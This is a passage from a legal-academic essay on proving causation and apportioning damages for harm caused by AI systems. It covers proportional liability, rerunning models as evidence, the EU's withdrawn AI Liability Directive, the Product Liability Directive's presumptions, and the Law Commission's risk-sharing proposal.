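Under a proportional rule, earlier mental illness would matter, but it would not necessarily make *p* small. Suppose that leaving out a safeguard adds one case of serious harm per 10,000 users in every group. In a group that would otherwise have one case per 10,000, *p* is 50%. In a more vulnerable group that would otherwise have nine, *p* is 10%. But if leaving out the safeguard doubles the rate in each group, *p* is 50% in both. A defendant that points to an existing illness therefore also needs evidence of how much the safeguard helps people with that illness. Since developers build such safeguards mainly for vulnerable users, a court should not assume that the effect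 is the same for everyone.

### Comparing harm rates and rerunning the model

The most direct way to estimate *p* is to compare the rates of harm with and without the safeguard in groups of users who are otherwise alike. If a developer introduces a safeguard for randomly chosen users first, the difference in harm between them and the rest is good evidence of its effect. Comparing users before and after a change gives weaker evidence, because other things may have changed too. Both methods require knowing which users were harmed, which a chatbot's developer may never learn.

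An expert can also give the same recorded input to two versions of a model, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice. If diagnostic software always gives the same output for the same scan, one run on each version shows whether the tested version would have found the tumour. A chatbot's answers vary, so the expert must run each version many times. Suppose the released version gives dangerous advice in 30 of 100 runs and the version with the safeguard does so in 6. The safeguard then prevents at least 24 of every 30 dangerous answers, or 80%.

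Rerunning the AI cannot show whether a person would have acted differently. A user who received safer advice might have ignored it or asked another chatbot. In a long conversation, the user's next recorded message may also not make sense once the safer version gives a different reply, so an expert can test each reply separately but cannot rerun the whole conversation. To judge what the user would have done, a court needs other evidence, such as how often users in a similar position seek help after seeing a warning.

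Reruns also depend on good records.

| Record | What it is for | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The full input, including earlier messages and any documents the model retrieved | Giving both versions the same case | The court has only harm rates for groups of users |
| The model version, its instructions and its settings | Recreating the system that the victim used | Experts have to use a substitute and will disagree about how similar it is |
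| The safer version, or the data needed to build it | Making the comparison | Experts have to decide what a careful developer would have built |
| What the doctor or user saw and did | Judging whether a better output would have changed the decision | The court has to rely on how people usually behave |
| What happened to users of each version | Calculating *r*₁ and *r*₀ | The court has no harm rates to compare |

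The safer version may never have existed, and a later release is a poor substitute if it differs in many other ways.

When records are missing, the case law gives victims mixed support. In *Hotson*, a 1987 decision that Lord Hoffmann relied on, a boy fell out of a tree and the hospital failed to diagnose his broken hip for five days. By then nobody could tell whether enough blood vessels had survived the fall to save the joint. The trial judge put the chance at 25% and awarded damages for it, but the Lords reversed the award, even though the hospital's own failure to examine the boy had left him without evidence. Mandagere describes an English principle of reading the victim's evidence generously, which could lead to a better result when a developer has failed to keep logs. The principle works best alongside a duty to keep records and disclose them.

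### What harm rates can prove

Even perfect records of how many people each version harms may not determine *p*. In 1988 the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins showed that the number of extra cases in an exposed group can be smaller than the number of cases that the exposure caused. The computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl worked out the limits in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000). If the two groups are alike except for the breach, then

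lower bound = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *r*₁, or 0 if this is negative

upper bound = (1 − *r*₀) / *r*₁, or 1 if this is greater than 1

The lower bound is the formula that Stremitzer and Tabbach use for *p*. In the example of the untested diagnostic software, *r*₁ is 10% and *r*₀ is 6%, so the lower bound is 40%. The upper bound is above 1, so *p* could be as high as 100%.

The example assumed that the 60 patients whom the tested version would have harmed were all among the 100 whom the untested version did harm. A real court would know only the two totals, which is why the range is so wide. The tested version might have harmed 60 different patients. In that case the breach injured all 100 and spared 60 others, so *p* is 100%, even though the harm rates are the same as in the example.

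A court can set *p* at 40% only if it assumes that the breach protected nobody, meaning that the untested version harmed everyone whom the tested version would have harmed. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity. It is reasonable for a filter that only blocks dangerous answers, but doubtful when a developer retrains a model, because retraining can correct some errors and introduce others.

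Without this assumption, the test of whether a breach doubled the risk is too strict. A doubled risk shows that *p* is at least 50%, but *p* may be above 50% even when the risk rose by much less. Similarly, in *Herskovits*, the delay may have shortened the lives of some of the 61 patients who would have died within five years anyway, but the five-year survival figures do not measure this.

Reruns can narrow the range. If the software always gives the same output for the same scan, running both versions on all 1,000 scans shows which patients the tested version would have harmed. For a chatbot, some uncertainty remains. In the example with 30 and 6 dangerous answers, the lower bound is 80%. But if the two versions' random choices are unrelated, the safer version would have given a harmless answer 94% of the time, whatever the released version did, so *p* for the output is 94%. Further reruns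 cannot show which figure is right.

### Net harm or everyone harmed

Separating the patients into groups can also narrow the range. Suppose half of the 1,000 patients were scanned on a new type of scanner and half on an old type, and that correcting the software would have made it much better with the new type and worse with the old one.

| Scanner | Harmed by the untested version | Harmed by the tested version | Injured by the breach, at least |
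|---|---|---|---|
| New | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| Old | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Both | 100 | 60 | 70 |

The breach injured at least 70 patients and spared at least 30. The net increase is still 40 injured patients, or €4m, but those it injured lost at least €7m. A court has to choose which amount the developer should pay.

For deterrence, €4m is the better award because the test would have saved society only that much. But charging €7m, like other excessive awards for negligence, distorts behaviour only if courts demand too much care.

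Liability of €7m is fairer because, if everyone knew the facts, the ordinary rule would give each of the 70 full damages, and the developer could not deduct anything for the 30 whom it spared by luck. Where the evidence supports it, €7m therefore seems the better answer. Patients scanned on the new scanner would each receive 87.5% of their loss, and those scanned on the old one would receive nothing. Where a court has only the overall rates, the victims can prove no more than €4m. Charging the developer €10m because *p* might be 100% would make it pay for harm that it may not have caused.

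### Causal AI as evidence

In *Causal AI* (2024), the German tort scholar Gerhard Wagner argues that AI will soon be able to identify causes in data that did not come from experiments. Such a system combines the data with a causal model, a diagram of which factors affect which others, with equations for the size of each effect. It can then estimate the effect of changing one factor. Wagner thinks this could settle in moments the kind of dispute that took decades for cigarettes, asbestos and the drug DES.

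For AI harms, the method would be most useful for estimating *r*₁ and *r*₀ when no developer has run an experiment. Users who talk about self-harm, for example, are more likely both to trigger a safeguard and to come to harm, so a simple comparison could make the safeguard look dangerous. A good causal model would correct for this. Wagner acknowledges that a factor missing from the data can still distort the result, and that people may choose the wrong model.

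He also expects the main gains to come in showing whether a type of product causes a type of harm, while courts ask what caused a particular injury. Even with the exact harm rates for both versions, a system could only place *p* between 40% and 100% in the software example. It could produce a single figure by adding equations for how each patient would respond to each version. But one set of equations could have the tested version harm 60 of the patients harmed by the other version, while another could have it harm 60 different patients, and both would match the harm rates. If an expert presents a single figure from causal AI, the court should ask which assumption produced it and whether reruns of the victim's own case support that assumption.

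## European and British alternatives: presumptions, disclosure and risk sharing

European lawmakers have responded to the same gaps in the evidence mostly by changing what a victim must prove, not the amount of damages. Their main tool is the presumption of causation. Once the victim establishes certain facts, the court treats causation as proved unless the defendant rebuts the presumption.

### The expert report of 2019

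The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, set up an independent group to study how liability law should respond to AI. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019) kept the general rule that victims must prove what harmed them. It recommended easing that burden where a balance of six factors justifies it:

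- how likely it is that the technology at least contributed to the harm
- how likely it is that the harm came from the technology or from another cause within the same sphere
- the risk that a known defect played a part, even if its effect is not obvious
- how far anyone can trace and understand what the technology did
- how far anyone can obtain and understand the data it collected and generated
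- the kind and degree of harm that it caused or could have caused

The group therefore treats probability as a reason to help the victim prove causation, and none of the report's 34 key findings uses it to divide the damages. The group would make companies that cooperate to supply parts of one system jointly and severally liable if the victim can show that one of the parts caused the harm but not which one. This rule might cover an alarm maker and the company that writes its software. It would not have covered the makers of the drug DES, and it would not cover rival AI developers whose models an attacker might have used.

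The group also wanted producers to build logging into their products where the records are typically essential and the cost is proportionate. If the logs were missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to them, the court would presume whatever the missing information was needed to prove, which could include causation. The proposal would help least with open releases, where the developer cannot keep logs.

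In *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Bertolini and Episcopo (2021) question the expert group's preference for changing the rules of evidence rather than the substance of liability. The legislation that followed took the same approach.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed the *EU AI Liability Directive*, which would have adjusted the burden of proof in negligence claims over AI and left most other questions to national law. Article 4 contained a presumption of causation for part of the causal chain. Courts would have presumed that a developer's fault led to the AI system's output, but the victim would still have had to prove that the output led to the harm.

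Suppose a hospital uses software to sort scans, and doctors look only at the scans it flags. The developer trained the software on poor data, the software fails to flag a tumour, and the patient dies. Her family would have gone through these steps:

1. Prove the developer's fault, meaning a breach of a duty intended to prevent this kind of harm. If the developer disobeyed an order to disclose evidence, the court could presume the breach.
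2. Show that the poor data was "reasonably likely" to have influenced the software's failure to flag the tumour.
3. Prove that this failure gave rise to the patient's death.
4. Ask the court to presume that the poor data caused the failure. The developer could then try to rebut the presumption.

For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, a claim against the developer required a breach of particular duties in that Act, such as those on training data or human oversight. The presumption also did not apply if the developer showed that the family could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other systems, it applied only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove.

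The third step would have defeated many claims. If the missed tumour cut the patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%, as in *Herskovits*, the probability that earlier detection would have saved her is only 19%. Her family could not prove that the software's failure caused her death, so they could not use the presumption.

In other cases the presumption would have been too generous. Suppose there is a 40% chance that better data would have led the software to flag the tumour, and a 60% chance that a flag would have saved the patient. If the two are independent, the probability that the developer's fault caused the death is 24%. A court that accepted 40% as reasonably likely would still have awarded full damages.

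A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, also excluded harm caused by a human decision that merely took an AI system's advice into account. The stated reason was that causation is no harder to prove in such cases than in cases without AI. That is doubtful, because when a doctor reads the software's report before deciding, the family has to prove both what better software would have reported and what the doctor would have done with that report.

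In *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023), the German legal scholar Philipp Hacker called the European Commission's approach half-hearted because it relied mainly on disclosure and narrow presumptions. He wanted a single regulation that applied uniformly across the EU.

The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026 that split the parties that support the Commission's president. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the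 EU a full rulebook. However, the AI Act gives injured people no right to damages, so it cannot replace a liability rule.

### Disclosure under the new Product Liability Directive

The European Union did adopt a companion proposal as *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. The directive counts AI systems as products and their developers as manufacturers, whether customers install the software or use it online.

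Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. A company that suffers a cyberattack has no claim, nor does an applicant who is turned down for a job because of biased recruitment software. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the victim can sue the manufacturer instead.

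The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and older products remain under the 1985 rules. Member states must change their national laws by the same date, according to Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*. If a state misses the deadline, a victim there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, because a directive binds states. Judges would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows.

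Under Article 9, a victim who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understood form. A defendant can request evidence from the victim too, such as medical records or the victim's copy of a conversation with a chatbot.

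Disclosure would give experts many of the records they need to rerun a model. But Article 9 covers only evidence the defendant already has, so victims cannot use it to get logs that nobody kept. It also does not clearly oblige a developer to build and test a safer version for the victim's benefit.

### The presumptions, and liability for the whole loss

Under Article 10, the victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Several presumptions then soften that requirement.

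| What happens or what the victim shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causation is likely | A defect, causation or both |

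A developer that withholds its evidence therefore faces a presumption of defect, but not automatically a presumption of causation. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies proposed a broader presumption, covering anything the missing logs were needed to prove.

Group evidence also helps more with defects than with causation. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 case in which the EU's Court of Justice allowed courts to treat pacemakers as defective because their product group had an unusually high failure rate, without proof that each device was faulty. The same reasoning should work well for AI, since every copy of an AI model is identical. But the loss in the pacemaker case was the cost of surgery to replace the devices, which clearly resulted from the risk of failure. A patient who says that software missed her tumour still has to show that the defect caused her injury.

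When two or more companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable. If a company sells diagnostic software that contains another company's defective model, an injured patient can claim her whole loss from either, which protects her if one is insolvent. National law determines how the companies share the cost, although a small software supplier can agree with the manufacturer in advance that it will not have to contribute.

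Article 12 makes companies share liability only after the victim has established that each of them is liable, so it does not solve the problem of an uncertain source. A victim who was harmed by one of two unconnected chatbots, and cannot show which, can establish at best a 50% probability that a given developer's chatbot caused the harm. Whether a court could presume causation on that evidence depends on the meaning of "likely".

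### How likely is "likely"?

The presumption for difficult cases, in Article 10(4), is the most important one for AI. The recitals mention machine learning as an example of the complexity that can justify it, and the victim does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes causation hard to prove. She does have to show that the defect is a likely cause of her injury, but the directive sets no numerical threshold for "likely".

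"Likely" could be read to mean a probability above 50%. In Germany, this reading would lower the formal standard of proof considerably but, if Kleinschmidt is right, might change little in practice. In Ireland, where the standard is already the balance of probabilities, it would change nothing, because a victim who could show a probability above 50% would win without the presumption.

A lower threshold, such as 40%, would give the presumption some effect in every member state. It also fits the structure of the directive, under which a claim need only be plausible before disclosure, and "likely" presumably falls between that and ordinary proof. However, people do not usually call something likely if it probably did not happen, and according to the recitals, the aim is to avoid reversing the burden of proof. The argument for a lower threshold seems stronger, but the Court of Justice will probably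 have to settle the question.

The standard for rebuttal matters just as much. Suppose the evidence puts *p* at 45% and the court presumes causation. If the defendant only needs to show that the defect probably made no difference, it wins, because the probability of that is 55%. German procedure generally requires a party rebutting a legal presumption to convince the judge fully of the opposite, so 55% would not be enough. Article 10 allows rebuttal but sets no standard for it, so the same facts could lead to full damages in Germany and none in Ireland.

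### Comparing the awards

The next table shows the award for a loss of €100,000 under each rule. In the columns for the presumption, the victim meets all the other conditions for applying it and the defendant does not rebut it.

| *p* | Ordinary rule | Presumption if "likely" means over 50% | Presumption if "likely" means over 40% | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | €0 | €0 | €0 | €30,000 |
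| 45% | €0 | €0 | €100,000 | €45,000 |
| 60% | €100,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 | €60,000 |

With a threshold of 40%, the presumption lets a claimant win when *p* is 45%, but the claimant still recovers full damages rather than a share based on *p*. Suppose three defective products each injure 100 people, with losses of €100,000 per person and a *p* of 30%, 45% and 60%. The defects add €13.5m of harm. The manufacturers would pay €10m under the ordinary rule, €20m under the presumption and €13.5m under the proportional rule.

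The one real advantage of a presumption is that it gives the defendant a reason to produce evidence. Suppose the product with a *p* of 45% is diagnostic software that always gives the same output for the same scan. The developer has kept the scans and could rerun them on a corrected version to find out which 55 patients would have been harmed anyway. Under the presumption, doing so cuts its bill from €10m to €4.5m, and the 45 patients whom the defect injured receive full compensation. Under the proportional rule, the developer pays €4.5m whether or not it reruns the scans, so it has no financial reason to help identify those patients.

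If the scans no longer exist, the presumption makes the developer pay €10m for €4.5m of harm. That may be a suitable sanction if the developer should have kept them. It is much harder to justify if no record that could reasonably be expected would have shown which patients the defect injured. In that case the proportional rule is better.

A member state could not easily combine the directive with proportional damages. States may not adopt rules stricter or more lenient than the directive's on the matters it covers, and its recitals call for "full and proper compensation". National law governs how compensation is calculated, so a state might argue that a proportional award is just a method of calculation. But reducing damages because causation is uncertain would be hard to reconcile with a presumption that treats causation as established. States have more freedom in negligence claims, which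 the directive leaves to national law.

### Strict liability

Another alternative is to stop requiring proof of fault. Andrea Bertolini, one of the two critics of the expert report, recommended this for high-risk AI systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a 2025 study for the European Parliament. He would make a single operator liable to the victim, who would not have to work out which company in the supply chain was responsible. Li, Faure and Havu examine the choice using economics in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (2022). They argue that liability rules should give each party along the supply chain an incentive to reduce harm, because people still make many of the decisions that determine how safe an AI system is.

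Strict liability can make causation easier to prove. If a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, nobody doubts that the robot caused her fall. Under negligence law, she must also prove that a careful company's robot would have avoided her. If the operator is strictly liable for any harm the robot does, she doesn't have to prove this. The Product Liability Directive helps her less, because she must link her injury to a defect, so a court has to consider what a robot without the defect would have done.

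Even the most generous form of strict liability does not help much when the AI system is only one possible cause. Suppose that among 10,000 vulnerable people, 10 suffer serious harm in a year if they use no chatbot, 12 if they use a carefully built one, and 15 if they use one from a careless developer. Under negligence law, a court would compare 15 with 12, so *p* is 3/15, or 20%. If the developer is strictly liable for all harm from its chatbot, the court would compare 15 with 10, and *p* rises to 5/15, or 33%. Under the ordinary threshold, none of the 15 victims would recover anything in either case. Proportional damages would give each of them 20% of the loss under negligence law and 33% under strict liability.

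### The Law Commission's risk-sharing mechanism

Britain has left the EU and does not have to follow the new directive. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has set out how English judges might adapt the existing law. Separately, the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, is running a project that could lead to new legislation. Its consultation, *Product liability*, opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

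The Law Commission is reviewing the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability for defective products. The few reported cases under the Act suggest that claimants struggle to prove both defect and causation in technically complex disputes. The Commission provisionally proposes that the Act cover software and AI systems, including those supplied by download. It would also extend the final deadline for claims to 25 years where harm is latent, which would help claimants if injuries from AI took as long to appear as those from the drug DES.

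The Law Commission's most unusual proposal is for cases in which the evidence presents "exceptional" difficulties. The court would presume a defect unless the defendant rebutted it, and a "risk-sharing mechanism" would also be available. The presumption resembles the EU's, although the Law Commission's list of key proposals does not mention a presumption of causation. The list also does not define the risk-sharing mechanism or specify who would share the loss and whether the shares would be based on probability.

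If they did, the mechanism would be a form of proportional liability, extending to product claims an approach that English courts have so far confined mainly to asbestos cases. A fixed split would be simpler but less accurate. Suppose the manufacturer paid half of every loss in a difficult case. For 100 victims who each lost €100,000, it would pay €5m. That is close to the €4.5m of harm the defect added if *p* is 45%, but five times the €1m it added if *p* is 10%. Under a fixed split, a safety improvement that lowered *p* without removing the defect would reduce the manufacturer's payments only if it also reduced the number of victims.

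The test for when a rule applies could matter as much as how the rule divides liability. The EU's presumption requires "excessive" difficulties, while the Law Commission refers to "exceptional" ones. Serious difficulty in proving causation may be normal for opaque AI systems. If courts compared each claim with other AI claims, few would seem exceptional, so legislation would need to specify a comparison with product claims in general.
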